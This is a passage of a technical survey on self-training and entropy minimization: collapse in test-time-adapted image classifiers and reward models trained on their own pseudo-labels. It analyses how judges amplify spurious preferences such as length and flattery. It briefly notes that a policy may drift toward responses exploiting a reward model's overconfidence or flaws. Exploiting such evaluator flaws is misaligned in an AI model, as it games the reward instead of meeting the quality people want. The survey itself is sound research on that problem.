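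Ties can also reverse the result. Suppose a = 3 and b = 0.6 as before, but half of the pairs have no winner (q = 0), as happens when a policy solves a problem half the time. The judge is still right on 99.4% of the pairs that have a winner, but the weight on length now grows at a rate of about 0.16. A threshold of 0.8 removes about three quarters of the ties, but the remaining ties still increase the weight on length under thresholded pseudo-labeling.

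Chen, Wei and colleagues describe a similar failure in a classifier that is right and extremely confident on most examples but unsure about a few. Its average loss is low, so it looks like a good starting point. But the confident examples have almost no effect on training, so the unsure ones determine most of the updates and increase the weight on the spurious feature. A judge that is certain about easy pairs and undecided on hard ones is in much the same position.

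Their experiments with neural networks fit the theory. In one, they colored handwritten digits so that color matched the digit 95% of the time in the labeled data and was unrelated to it in the unlabeled data. Self-training raised accuracy on the new data from 82% to 91%. When they strengthened the match to 97%, the starting classifier relied more on color and was 72% accurate. Self-training then lowered its accuracy to 67%. In another experiment, a network learned to predict gender from photographs of celebrities in which hair color matched gender perfectly. Self-training on photographs without that match raised accuracy from 81% to 88%, though here the researchers also continued training on the labeled photographs.

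They also checked the mechanism on a two-class version of the digit task. The theory predicts that self-training will move a digit's average score across colors further from zero, without changing its sign, and make the score vary less with color. This happened for 9,251 of 10,000 test digits.

The hardest condition for a judge to meet may be that the spurious feature is unrelated to quality in the unlabeled data, since features such as length are sometimes correlated with quality. The separation condition is also doubtful for pairs of responses from one policy, because their quality gaps are densest at zero. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Sharpening could still help when they fail, but the theorem gives no reason to expect that it will.

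More recent theory looks at weak-to-strong generalization, in which a strong student model learns from a weaker teacher's pseudo-labels. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) models a spurious correlation as an imbalance between groups. For a judge, the minority group might be the pairs in which the shorter response is better. If this group makes up the same share of the teacher's labeled data and the student's unlabeled data, the student always improves on its teacher, given enough pseudo-labels. If the shares differ, the gain shrinks with the square of the difference and may disappear.

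This seems to conflict with the digit experiments, where self-training helped even though the correlation differed completely between the labeled and unlabeled data. One likely reason is that the two methods use different labels. In the theorem by Chen, Wei and colleagues, the classifier relabels the data after each step, so early improvements can correct later labels. The student in the newer work learns from another model's labels, which include that model's mistakes. As a remedy, Liu, Dong and Lei propose retraining the student on the examples it is most confident about. They report that this works, but it relies on the student's confidence already following the right feature.

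### What semi-supervised learning can guarantee

Both positive results depend on assumptions about the data. In *The Pessimistic Limits and Possibilities of Margin-based Losses in Semi-supervised Learning*, Krijthe and Loog (2016) study what can be guaranteed without such assumptions. They call a method safe if adding unlabeled data never produces a worse classifier than training on the labeled data alone, whatever the true labels of the unlabeled data are. A classifier is worse if it has a higher training loss on all the data, computed with the true labels.

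For linear classifiers, they prove that no safe method can improve on the original if the loss only falls as the score moves toward the correct label. The usual reward-model loss, −ln sigmoid(m), behaves this way. To see why the result holds, suppose the true label of each unlabeled example is the one its score moved away from under the new classifier. The loss on these examples then can't have fallen, and the loss on the labeled examples has risen because the original classifier was the only one that minimized it. The new classifier is therefore worse under this labeling.

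So if a linear judge starts at the minimum of its labeled loss, no sharpening objective can provide this kind of guarantee. But the standard is very strict, because it must hold even for a labeling under which every change in the judge's scores was a mistake. Most developers would accept some risk of that. The standard also concerns loss, not accuracy, and a judge can get more verdicts right while its loss rises if its few remaining errors become very confident. Krijthe and Loog note that a weaker guarantee about average performance might be possible.

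They also found an exception in which making extreme scores more moderate, the opposite of sharpening, reduces the loss. With labels of +1 and −1, the quadratic loss (1 − label × score)² is lowest when the score equals the label, and it rises again if the score goes further. If an unlabeled example has a score of 2, lowering it toward 1 therefore reduces the loss whichever label is correct. When all the unlabeled examples have scores above +1 or below −1, a safe improvement of this kind always exists.

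In their chapter of the volume by Chapelle and colleagues, Cozman and Cohen use a made-up task to show how unlabeled data can hurt a classifier. The task is to predict a baby's sex from whether the mother craved chocolate and whether she gained less than 15 pounds. In the data, sex affects craving and craving affects weight gain, but the classifier wrongly assumes that craving and weight gain are unrelated once the sex is known. With labeled data, it still makes the best possible predictions and is wrong about 15% of the time. As unlabeled data come to dominate the training set, its error rises to 22%.

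The extra error comes from the wrong assumption that craving and weight gain are related only through the baby's sex. The two are correlated in the unlabeled data, and to fit that correlation, the classifier overestimates how strongly sex is related to weight gain. Its estimate of the chance of a small weight gain rises from 0.60 to 0.78 for girls and falls from 0.25 to 0.07 for boys. As a result, it now predicts a girl instead of a boy for mothers who craved chocolate and gained little weight.

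Cozman, Cohen and Cirelo prove in *Semi-Supervised Learning of Mixture Models and Bayesian Networks* that, as the data grow, training maximizes a weighted average of how well the model fits the inputs together with their labels and how well it fits the inputs alone. If the model can represent the true distribution, the same solution maximizes both, and unlabeled data help. If it can't, the best solution for each may differ, and a large unlabeled set can outweigh the labels. Unlabeled data can then increase the error even when more labeled data would reduce it.

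Whether unlabeled data helps also depends on how much labeled data there is. On a census dataset, unlabeled records helped a classifier that had 30 labeled examples but could hurt classifiers with more. With few labels, the classifier's estimates are so noisy that unlabeled data can help by making them steadier, even if it also biases them.

These results concern classifiers that model how the inputs arise. A reward model doesn't do this, so the results apply to it only by analogy, but the cause of the damage seems similar. Lists, headings and length probably occur together in many responses, much as craving and weight gain do in the example. A judge that has learned to favor one of them could lower its entropy by relying on the whole group. The analogy also suggests that sharpening is more likely to hurt a judge trained on many good labels than one trained on very few.

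### Does the text cause the verdict?

*On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) offers another way to tell when unlabeled data can help. It assumes that the mechanism turning a cause into an effect contains no information about how often each cause occurs. Under this assumption, more unlabeled inputs don't help a model predict an effect from its cause, because they reveal only how common the causes are. They can help when a model predicts a cause from its effect, as in digit recognition, where the writer's intention to write a 7 produces the image.

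The paper's evidence is a reanalysis of results from three earlier studies, with no theorems or new experiments. *Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters* (2021) later found the same pattern in language tasks, using a decipherment experiment and a review of published results. It also allows that unlabeled data can help when a hidden third factor affects both the input and the label.

By this reasoning, unlabeled responses should often be useless to a judge, because the text causes the label. An annotator chooses between two responses after reading them, and a proof's validity depends on its text. But a policy that understands a problem may write differently from one that is guessing, and its understanding also affects whether the answer is correct. Understanding is then a hidden factor that influences both the text and the label, so unlabeled responses could contain some useful information.

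The web-page method from the first section fits the theory better because the label comes first, as it does with digits. The researchers decide which response will be the real continuation, and the text follows from that decision.

The causal argument is weakest for pretrained judges because it covers only what a learner can find out from the distribution of its inputs. A large language model may already know a good deal about quality that its verdicts don't yet reflect. Training on unlabeled responses might bring out that knowledge without teaching the model anything new about which responses are better. Experiments would have to show whether it does.

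If the text causes the label, changing the policy may produce new kinds of responses, but it doesn't change what makes a response good. However, Schölkopf and colleagues point out that a model trained on limited data may learn a simple rule that fits only where its data were common. A rule like "longer is better" could work well enough on the old policy's responses and fail on the new ones.

### Biases that sharpening could start from

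*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) measured spurious preferences in four reward models and three language models used as judges. It tested five features: length, list structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each feature, a language model rewrote a response to each of 100 questions to increase that feature while keeping the rest as similar as possible. People then compared 100 pairs for each feature, with three votes per pair.

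The evaluators preferred the structured version in 89.5% of comparisons and the longer version in 60.1%. The preference for structure is less worrying because people mostly liked the structured versions too. The reward models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of those pairs, but on more than half of the pairs for jargon and for vagueness. The language-model judges preferred the flattering version about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

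On average, the five features had a correlation of +0.36 with a reward model's verdicts and −0.12 with human choices. The difference may come partly from the reward models' training data. In a sample of 2,500 labeled pairs, annotators chose the response with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one response contained it, and the response with structure 65.5% of the time when only one had it. The reward models seem to have turned small tendencies like these into stronger preferences during ordinary training with labels.

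Sharpening could strengthen these kinds of preferences further, but the percentages alone don't show how quickly. They measure how often a feature is preferred, not how much it changes the score. In the length example, both the weight on a feature and its variance mattered. A 60% preference for longer responses could therefore be more dangerous than a 90% preference for lists if lengths vary a lot in the unlabeled data and lists are rare.

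Bharadwaj and colleagues also tried to remove the biases, using human labels. They took pairs in which neither response had a given feature, rewrote the rejected response to add that feature, and trained the reward models to keep rejecting the rewritten response. The models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and their RewardBench scores barely changed. The largest improvements were for vagueness and jargon. But disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure, which people often like, and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery, which the reward models had already favored less than people did.

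## Collapse in classifiers adapted on unlabeled test data

Researchers have studied sharpening over long periods mainly in image classifiers that keep training after deployment. In this setup, called test-time adaptation, an already trained classifier receives a stream of unlabeled images that differ from its training data, for example because of fog or a noisy camera. It predicts a category for each image, then trains on its own predictions. The researchers have the true labels but withhold them from the classifier, so they can measure its accuracy throughout.

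### How Tent adapts a classifier

Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, made entropy minimization the usual objective in this field. They had observed that a classifier's more confident predictions were more often right, and that stronger image corruption raised both entropy and error. Their method, also called Tent, adapts only the network's normalization layers. Such a layer rescales each channel x of the network's internal signal:

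x′ = γ (x − μ)/σ + β.

Here μ and σ are the channel's mean and standard deviation, and γ and β are a learned scale and shift. A network with batch normalization normally uses μ and σ from its training data. Tent recomputes them on each batch of test images, then takes one gradient step on γ and β to lower the entropy of the batch's predictions. The scales and shifts are less than 1% of the parameters, and the rest stay fixed. The batches held 64 images for ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 categories) and 128 for smaller datasets.

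On ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of corruption to ImageNet photographs at five strengths, Tent had an error of 44.0%, compared with 49.9% for recomputing μ and σ without any entropy step. On CIFAR-10-C, a similar test with ten categories, recomputing μ and σ cut the error at the highest strength from 40.8% to 17.3%, and the entropy step lowered it to 14.3%. Almost nine tenths of the improvement on CIFAR-10-C therefore came from recomputing μ and σ, which involves no sharpening.

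Tent also failed in one of the original experiments, where it raised the error of a classifier trained on handwritten digits from 71.3% to 79.8% on photographs of house numbers. It did better with a classifier trained on house numbers, lowering the error on handwritten digits from 18.2% to 10.0% in one pass.

### What a longer test revealed

Early experiments usually adapted a fresh copy of the classifier to each corruption. *RDumb* (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) instead introduced a benchmark with 7.5 million images per run, ten times as many as its predecessor. Each image has two corruptions, and one fades over successive images while the other grows. The researchers chose the combinations so that an unadapted classifier's accuracy stays at about 34%, 17% or 2%, depending on the difficulty level. They count a classifier as collapsed once it is less accurate than the unadapted one.

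The table gives average accuracy for a standard network, ResNet-50. ETA minimizes prediction entropy only on images where it is already fairly low, and skips images whose predictions resemble the running average. EATA adds a penalty for moving the weights far from their starting values. RDumb uses ETA's objective but restores the original weights every 1,000 steps.

| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
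|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 34.1% | 17.3% | 1.5% |
| Recomputed statistics only | 42.6% | 27.9% | 6.8% |
| Tent | 3.9% | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| ETA | 41.4% | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| EATA | 48.2% | 35.4% | 8.7% |
| RDumb | 49.3% | 38.9% | 9.6% |

Recomputing the statistics helped at every level, so Tent's entropy steps must have caused its collapse. ETA looked stable on the shorter benchmark, with 43.8% accuracy, and collapsed on the medium level only in the longer test. EATA did not collapse with ResNet-50, but with a vision transformer it ended at 38.5% on the medium level, below the unadapted model's 42.0%. RDumb reached 50.2% with the same transformer.

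Resetting works here because the benefit of adaptation comes early. On the corruptions used for tuning, ETA's accuracy peaked after about 200 steps and then fell more slowly than it had risen. The exact reset interval made little difference in the tuning runs, where accuracy was 44.4% with a reset every 250 steps, 46.7% with one every 1,000 and 46.4% with one every 2,000. But Press and colleagues needed labels to make that comparison, and a developer without labels would have to guess when the decline begins.

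Resetting also can't help if the first few hundred steps are already harmful. On the hard level, a Swin transformer had an accuracy of 9.3% without adaptation and 8.0% with RDumb.

### Why early success turns into failure

*RDumb* includes a small model that reproduces the rise and fall. The data are two overlapping clouds of points in a plane, one for each class. The classifier is a batch normalization layer followed by logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the coordinates into a probability. After training, the researchers rotate the clouds slightly and add noise mostly at right angles to the direction that separates the classes. Tent then adjusts the normalization layer's two scale parameters.

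When the noise has a variance of 4 in its main direction, accuracy rises and stays high. When the variance is 25, the classifier first turns toward the direction that separates the classes, then continues past it toward the main direction of the noise. Entropy keeps falling while accuracy rises and then collapses. The noise spreads the points widely, so a score that depends on it is usually far from zero, which makes the prediction confident.

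The judge in the previous section, which drifted from scoring quality to scoring length, failed for much the same reason. Unlike that judge, which got worse from the start, this classifier improves first because it passes through a good solution on the way to fitting the noise. A developer who checked accuracy only once, early on, would conclude that adaptation was working.

The model also predicts that the weights will keep growing. Press and colleagues found this growth in a real network too, but it became noticeable only well after accuracy had collapsed. Weight size would therefore be a poor early warning of collapse.

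*The Entropy Enigma* (Press, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2024) studied how real networks change during these two phases. The study ran Tent for 50,000 steps and tracked each image's embedding, the list of numbers that the network computes just before its final layer. In more than 98% of cases, the embeddings formed tighter and better-separated clusters, both while accuracy rose and while it fell.

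In the first phase, while accuracy rose, the clusters stayed close to the average embeddings of the original categories. In the second, they drifted away, and larger drifts went with larger losses of accuracy (a correlation of −0.79). The final layer had learned to recognize categories by their old positions, so well-separated clusters are not evidence that the classifier still assigns them to the right categories.

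The same paper tests whether Tent works by reinforcing predictions that are already right. The researchers took images with moderate noise, removed the 45% that the classifier initially got right, and adapted on the rest. Accuracy on separate images still rose by 10.5 percentage points, compared with 12.4 when they kept every image. Even after they removed all images whose true category was among the classifier's top ten guesses, accuracy rose by 7.9 points.

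This is possible because all images share the same scales and shifts, so a step on one image also changes the predictions for others, as with the pairs in the judge example.

Chen and colleagues got a much worse result in a harsher version of this experiment. They adapted five networks only on misclassified images, using the strongest corruptions and one image at a time. Tent lowered average accuracy on the full dataset from 29.0% to 21.7%. The two experiments differ in several ways, so they don't show whether the stronger corruption or the smaller batches made wrong predictions harmful.

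### What tips a classifier into collapse

Batch normalization is one cause of collapse. In *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World*, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2023) point out that μ and σ become unreliable when a batch is very small, mixes several corruptions or contains mostly one category. They compared networks that use batch normalization with networks that use group or layer normalization, which compute μ and σ within a single image. The table shows Tent's accuracy at the strongest corruption level.

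| Network | No adaptation | One image at a time | Images sorted by category | Mixed corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, batch normalization | 18.0% | 0.1% | 2.1% | 2.3% |
| ResNet-50, group normalization | 30.6% | 21.5% | 22.0% | 13.4% |
| Vision transformer, layer normalization | 29.9% | 47.7% | 47.3% | 16.5% |

Replacing batch normalization helps a great deal but doesn't prevent every failure. When Niu and colleagues ran Tent on the group-normalization network with severe noise, the network eventually assigned nearly every image to one category. As the collapse began, the gradients suddenly became much larger and then shrank almost to zero, but they stayed stable with moderate noise. The researchers concluded that some noisy images produce large, misleading updates.

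SAR, a method for preventing this collapse, skips images whose prediction entropy is above 0.4 times the maximum. On the remaining images, it looks for weights that keep entropy low even when they change slightly, so that one bad update does less harm. It also restores the original weights if average entropy falls suspiciously low, since a collapsed model is extremely confident.

With images sorted by category, the vision transformer's average accuracy rose from 47.6% under plain entropy minimization to 53.1% with the filter, 54.5% with the second component and 58.2% with resets. Almost all of the gain from resets came from snow and frost, where accuracy rose from about 20% to nearly 50%. These results are consistent with large gradients causing collapse, but they don't isolate that cause, because the filter also removes uncertain images whose gradients are small.

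Another possible cause is that the classifier exploits the two shortcuts described earlier, inflating its scores and favoring one category. Chen and colleagues measured both while Tent adapted a network to images with snow. The scores grew rapidly, and the predictions for different images increasingly favored the same category. Inflation alone leaves each image's top category unchanged, so the direct cause of the lost accuracy is the shift toward one category.

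Their method, ZeroSiam, discourages these shortcuts by inserting a small trainable layer before the final one and minimizing entropy on the output that passes through it. A second loss term penalizes disagreement between this output and the prediction made without the extra layer. The small layer can learn a simple shortcut quickly, but this makes the two outputs diverge, which raises the penalty. In the experiment with only misclassified images, ZeroSiam raised average accuracy from 29.0% to 52.0%.

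*Adapt in the Wild* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) extends SAR by looking for signs of collapse inside the network. The method averages the embeddings of images from different categories and passes the result through the final layer. If the network treats the categories evenly, the prediction for this average should be close to uniform. The paper calls the departure from uniformity "inequity," and also measures how strongly the embedding dimensions correlate. Both measures were higher under severe noise even before adaptation began. Inequity then grew quickly early in adaptation, while the correlations jumped only when accuracy collapsed.

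Adding penalties for both made adaptation more stable. When a group-normalization network adapted to one corruption after another without resets, the original SAR averaged 27.4% accuracy, below the unadapted network's 30.6%. The extended method averaged 49.3%. Other methods that filter images, including two newer ones, scored close to zero on blur and weather corruptions.

If the imbalance exists before adaptation, the shift itself may be the first cause. Nielen, Ambekar and colleagues (2026) argue this in *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse*, using medical images. They trained a classifier to detect tumors in tissue images from one hospital, then adapted it to images from other hospitals that use different stains and scanners. About half of the images at each hospital contained tumor.

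| New hospital | Truly normal | Predicted normal before adaptation | Predicted normal after adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital 4 | 49.8% | 62.8% | 52.4% |
| Hospital 5 | 49.6% | 85.0% | 100.0% |

Before adaptation to Hospital 5, the classifier labeled only 15% of the images as tumors, so it must have missed at least 70% of the actual tumors. The new stains and scanners had apparently moved most tumor images into the region that the classifier treats as normal. Adaptation doesn't change the final layer, so that region's boundary stays fixed, and entropy minimization pushes the images inside it further from the boundary. Similarly, on ImageNet-C, fog led a classifier to label 25.5% of images as geysers when only 0.2% were. After adaptation, it labeled 99.3% of the images as geysers.

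To counter this, Nielen and colleagues divide each image's entropy loss by how often the classifier currently predicts that image's category. Across all pairs of hospitals, the ResNet's average accuracy, weighting both classes equally, was 87.4% without adaptation, 87.9% with Tent and 96.5% with their correction. Tent fell to chance on many individual pairs, which never happened with the corrected method.

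This supports their claim that an early imbalance drives collapse, at least where the true categories are about equally common. If tumors really were rare at the new hospital, giving them equal weight could itself cause errors. The imbalance explanation is compatible with the gradient explanation, since the images that drift across the boundary may be the ones that produce misleading updates.

### Why a confidence filter misses confident errors

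Many of these methods skip images with high entropy on the assumption that confident predictions are safer to train on. *Entropy is not Enough for Test-Time Adaptation* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2024) tested this assumption on Waterbirds, a dataset in which the background often matches the type of bird during training but not during testing. The images fall into four groups by bird type and background. In the group with the lowest accuracy, the most confident quarter of predictions was the least accurate. The classifier seemed to rely on the background when it was confidently wrong and on the bird when it was confidently right. It performed worse after adaptation with entropy-based methods than with no adaptation.

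The paper explains this with a linear classifier for two classes. Let v be an image's list of features, θ the weights and m = θ · v the score. Let Δ be the difference between the two classes' average features in the test data, so the difference between their average scores is θ · Δ. One entropy step of size η on this image, using the push from earlier, changes that difference by

η m p(1 − p) (v · Δ).

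If this quantity is negative, the step is harmful because it brings the two classes' average scores closer together. Entropy depends only on the size of m, but whether the step is harmful also depends on v · Δ.

Suppose a classifier adds a bird's shape score and its background score with equal weights of 1, and a higher total means "waterbird." In the test data, waterbirds average 1 point higher than landbirds on shape and 0.5 points lower on background. One image scores 2 on shape and 1 on background, and another scores 0.5 on shape and 2.5 on background. Both total 3, so the classifier gives each a 0.95 probability of being a waterbird, with an entropy of 0.19. Training on the first image widens the gap between the classes' average scores by 0.20η, where η is the learning rate, while training on the second narrows it by 0.10η. An entropy threshold can't keep one image and remove the other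 because their entropies are identical.

A stricter threshold may even select the images with the most extreme backgrounds. Similarly, if a judge ranks by length, a stricter threshold could select the pairs that differ most in length. Niu and colleagues acknowledge a related limit in their filter, which keeps some confident images that produce large gradients.

Lee, Jung and colleagues add a second test. Their method, DeYO, shuffles patches of the image to destroy the object's shape and checks how far the predicted category's probability falls. If it barely falls, the prediction probably didn't depend on shape, so the method skips the image. On Waterbirds, DeYO beat the unadapted classifier.

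But the test relies on knowing that shape is what matters. Nielen and colleagues report that, with a ResNet, DeYO improved accuracy on the hospital images but reduced it from 86.6% to 76.1% on tumor images from different organs. In the experiment with only misclassified images, DeYO did worse than no adaptation in 12 of 20 combinations of network and corruption type.

A comparable test for a judge might shuffle the steps of a proof, which preserves its length and vocabulary but breaks the argument. If the judge remained just as confident in its verdict, the verdict probably didn't depend on the reasoning. It is less clear which feature of an essay or a piece of advice such a test should disrupt.

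### From images to pairs of responses

Collapse can occur with only two categories, which matters for a pairwise judge because it has only two possible verdicts. The tumor classifier collapsed with two categories and group normalization, so neither a thousand categories nor batch normalization is necessary. The point-cloud model and the argument about confident errors also involve only two categories. Tent didn't collapse on the ten-category CIFAR-10-C images even after 100 million of them, which suggests that fewer categories make adaptation more stable.

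Some numerical settings don't transfer to a judge that chooses between two verdicts. SAR's filter keeps predictions with entropy below 0.4 times the maximum. With 1,000 categories, a prediction spread evenly over 15 of them would pass. With two, a verdict needs a probability of about 0.92 to pass. A developer who copied the rule would therefore train the judge on much more confident predictions than the filter selects with 1,000 categories, including any confident errors.

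The failures specific to batch normalization shouldn't affect most language-model judges, because language models generally use layer normalization or a close variant. For the same reason, these judges can't get the large improvement that came from recomputing μ and σ. But the vision transformer results show that entropy steps can help a network with layer normalization.

A prompted judge that favors the first response could fail as the tumor classifier did. If a judge picked the first response in 85% of randomly ordered pairs, entropy minimization might push that share toward 100%. Reweighting by predicted category or penalizing inequity could plausibly help, as the balance term can.

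These remedies don't help a reward model that scores two responses separately and subtracts one score from the other. The reweighting, like the balance term, has nothing to correct in such a model. Inequity doesn't help either, because the average difference between the two responses' embeddings is close to zero, which gives a prediction of 0.5 and an inequity of zero. A reward model that had drifted from rewarding correctness to rewarding length would look perfectly balanced on both measures.

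It is also unclear whether judges would get the early benefit. *The Entropy Enigma* links that benefit to tighter clusters that stay near their original categories. Photographs of birds and trucks form such clusters, but pairs of responses from one policy are most concentrated where the two responses are equally good.

Resetting would be easy to apply to a judge, but its success in *RDumb* depends partly on the benchmark's design. The unadapted classifier is about equally accurate throughout a run, so its original weights are always a reasonable starting point. In reinforcement learning, the original reward model could become less accurate as the policy drifts, so each reset would return to a worse starting point.

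All but one of the adaptation experiments above use image classifiers. Chen and colleagues instead minimized the entropy of a language model's own words while it solved mathematics problems. Average accuracy over four benchmarks rose from 24.6% to 25.4% with Tent and to 28.6% with ZeroSiam. On the hardest benchmark, a 30-problem competition, the model answered three more problems correctly with ZeroSiam. The model was writing solutions rather than grading them, and none of these papers measures how long a judge or reward model could adapt before it began to decline, or tests whether inequity would give an early warning in a judge that favors one position.

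## Reward models trained on their own verdicts

Since 2024, several groups have trained reward models on labels the models produced themselves. Average benchmark scores mostly rose, in some cases by more than ten points. But some of these models became less accurate on particular kinds of pairs, and the size of the gain depended heavily on how the researchers chose the pairs and what other information they used in training.

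### How a mistake confirms itself

A reward model that trains on its own wrong verdict will probably repeat the mistake with more confidence in the next round of labeling. Researchers call this confirmation bias. This feedback is even more direct in self-rewarding language models, where one network both writes and grades the responses.

Mistakes with a common cause, such as a preference for longer responses, do more harm than scattered mistakes because they all push the model in the same direction instead of partly cancelling out.

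The usual defense is to keep only confident labels. Suppose a reward model labels 1,000 pairs of three kinds:

| Kind of pair | Number of pairs | Typical confidence | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better response is longer | 500 | 0.95 | 490 |
| Responses are equally long | 400 | 0.60 | 240 |
| Better response is shorter | 100 | 0.90 | 20 |

The model is right on 75% of all pairs. A confidence threshold of 0.8 removes the pairs of equal length and leaves 600 pairs, on which the model is right 85% of the time. The remaining labels are more accurate, but a model trained on them would also learn to favor longer responses. The longer response is truly better in 83% of the remaining pairs but is labeled better in 95% of them.

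The threshold can't separate the 80 confident errors from the easy pairs because the model assigns about the same confidence to both. It also discards the 400 pairs on which the model had the most to learn.

### Three rounds of self-training

Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling, the method of He and colleagues, has five steps:

1. Train a reward model on a small labeled dataset.
2. Use it to pick the better response in each unlabeled pair.
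3. Keep the verdicts with a probability of at least 0.8 and treat them as labels.
4. Train a reward model on these pairs together with the labeled ones, using the ordinary loss.
5. Return to step 2 with the new model.

Each round starts from the original language model, not from the previous round's reward model. The new model therefore learns from a fixed list of labels, much as it would from a careless annotator's, and its predictions can differ from some of them. Relabeling the pairs after each round can then correct earlier mistakes.

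The researchers used a mixture of eight public datasets with 700,000 labeled pairs and hid most of the labels. Llama3-8B started with one sixteenth of the labels and Gemma-2B with one quarter. PairRM, a much smaller model that its developers had already trained to compare responses, learned only from its own verdicts on another dataset. The table shows average accuracy on RewardBench.

| Model | Before self-training | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Trained on all labels |
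|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 68.8% | 79.0% | 82.8% | 84.2% | 86.2% |
| Gemma-2B | 52.4% | 55.3% | 62.2% | 62.5% | 65.8% |
| PairRM | 58.0% | 68.7% | 69.0% | 70.1% | – |

Llama3-8B reached 83.7% without self-training when it had a quarter of the labels, so for this model three rounds of self-training helped about as much as 131,000 extra labels. However, He and colleagues chose the smaller labeled set because a model with a quarter of the labels had little room left to improve, so self-training would presumably have helped it much less.

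The better reward model also produced a better policy. Gemma-2B reward models labeled pairs of responses, and a separate copy of Gemma-2B was then trained on those labels. GPT-4 graded the resulting policy's answers to MT-Bench, a set of conversational questions, on a ten-point scale. The policy averaged 1.76 with labels from the initial reward model and 2.29 with labels from the self-trained one.

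PairRM's average conceals very different results by category:

| RewardBench category | PairRM before | PairRM after three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 90.2% | 91.5% |
| Chat Hard | 53.3% | 43.0% |
| Safety | 39.8% | 88.9% |
| Reasoning | 48.8% | 57.1% |

Safety accounts for the whole improvement. Averaged over the other three categories, accuracy slipped from 64.1% to 63.9%.

The safety result is also strange, because PairRM started out worse than chance in this category and its training data contained no labels to correct its errors. He et al. suggest that the unlabeled data filled a gap in PairRM's original training. Another possibility is that many of these verdicts depend on one feature, such as whether the response refuses a dangerous request. A small change in the weight on that feature could flip a large share of them at once, in this case from wrong to right.

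He and colleagues suggest that response length explains the Chat Hard results. They cite earlier findings that the Chat category favors longer responses while Chat Hard favors simpler ones. A model that favors longer responses therefore gains on Chat and loses on Chat Hard, and a small model may lack the capacity to handle both.

Gemma-2B's weakness on Chat Hard came from the labeled data, not from self-training. Its accuracy fell from 50.0% to 36.0% during the initial labeled training and was 35.7% after three rounds of self-training. Training on all the labels instead gave 37.5%. Llama3-8B also lost accuracy during labeled training, from 53.3% to 40.8%, but self-training then raised it to 59.2%.

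PairRM is the only one of the three models whose Chat Hard score clearly fell during self-training. The drop is consistent with a growing preference for longer responses, as in the earlier example, where the judge shifted from rewarding quality to rewarding length. A direct test would compare the lengths of the responses PairRM picks before and after self-training.

### What the calibration check covers

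He and colleagues also address the worry that self-training only makes a model more confident in its errors. After the initial labeled training, most of Gemma-2B's probabilities were near 0.5, and its accuracy was higher than its confidence. After three rounds of self-training, its confidence was higher and matched its accuracy more closely, especially for the most confident verdicts. They conclude that the added confidence reflects more accurate labels.

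However, anything that raises an underconfident model's confidence will improve its calibration at first, even if accuracy falls, as it did for the drifting judge. Gemma-2B's benchmark accuracy did rise, so it gained more than confidence, but the evidence for that comes from the benchmark's labels, not the calibration curve.

The confidence analysis uses pairs from the same mixture of datasets as the training data, so it is weak evidence about other kinds of pairs. On Chat Hard, for example, the self-trained Gemma-2B was overconfident. It was right on only 35.7% of pairs, and confidence in a choice between two responses is always at least 50%, so its average confidence exceeded its accuracy by at least 14 points. Self-training barely changed its accuracy on these pairs, so if its confidence rose as it did on the mixture, self-training made the overconfidence worse.

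Calibration measured on a mixture of pairs is an average, so overconfidence on one kind of pair and underconfidence on another can cancel out. This matters most when the reward model is used to train a policy, because the policy may drift toward the kind of response on which the reward model is overconfident.

### Comparing only the best and worst responses

A developer can also create pairs that should be easier to label. In *West-of-N*, Pace, Mallinson and colleagues (2024) sample 64 responses from the policy for each unlabeled prompt. A model that compares two responses at a time then finds the best and the worst through an elimination tournament. The method keeps only these two, as a new training pair.

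The main experiments used half of the human comparisons as labeled data and only the prompts from the other half. The table shows results for a reward model that grades summaries of Reddit posts. The last column gives the share of prompts on which a separate rating model rated the reward model's highest-scoring summary out of 64 above a single summary from the policy.

| Training data | Agreement with human comparisons | Favorite beats a single summary |
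|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | 70.9% | 85.2% |
| Human labels, plus self-labeled random pairs | 70.2% | 85.0% |
| Human labels, plus best against random | 69.5% | 87.0% |
| Human labels, plus best against worst | 72.5% | 90.4% |

Plain self-training therefore made the reward model slightly worse, but choosing the extremes produced a net gain. Pace and colleagues point out that doubling the human data typically adds about one point. But on this task the reward model only matched its teacher, the tournament model, which was trained on the same human labels and already had an accuracy of 72.5%.

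The paper also proves a guarantee that assumes the teacher's probability is within ε of the true probability on every pair, and that some pair has a response people would always prefer. The teacher's probability for that pair is therefore at least 1 − ε. As the pool of responses grows, the best-worst pair gets at least as high a probability, so its label is correct with probability at least 1 − 2ε.

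With ε = 0.05, the label is right at least 90% of the time. But confident errors break the assumption. If the teacher assigns a probability of 0.9 to a verdict whose true probability is 0.1, then ε is at least 0.8 and the theorem guarantees nothing.

Even correct labels can pass on a bias. Suppose the teacher's score is 0.61 times a response's quality plus 0.79 times its length, where both are independent and normally distributed with equal variance. This teacher picks the better of two random responses 71% of the time, about as often as the summary model above. The score gap between the best- and worst-scoring of 64 responses is about four times as wide as the gap between two random responses, and the higher-scoring response is better 99% of the time.

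The preferred response is also longer in almost every pair. Hardly any of the labels the student trains on are wrong, but it could fit them just as well by measuring length alone. Labeled pairs in which the better response is shorter would correct this, and Pace and colleagues mix in an equal number of human comparisons.

They recognize that choosing from a large pool of responses might favor ones that exploit the teacher's flaws, but they saw no sign of this with 64 responses. When they repeated the whole procedure, the reward model agreed less with human comparisons, but the responses it scored highest appeared to improve. They attribute this to the human comparisons covering other models' responses, and so missing improvements in how the reward model judges the policy's own. That is plausible, but the evidence that the responses improved comes from AI raters. The rating model they trained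 for summaries matches human judgments only about 71% of the time, and it may share some of the reward model's biases.

### Votes, filters and written reasons

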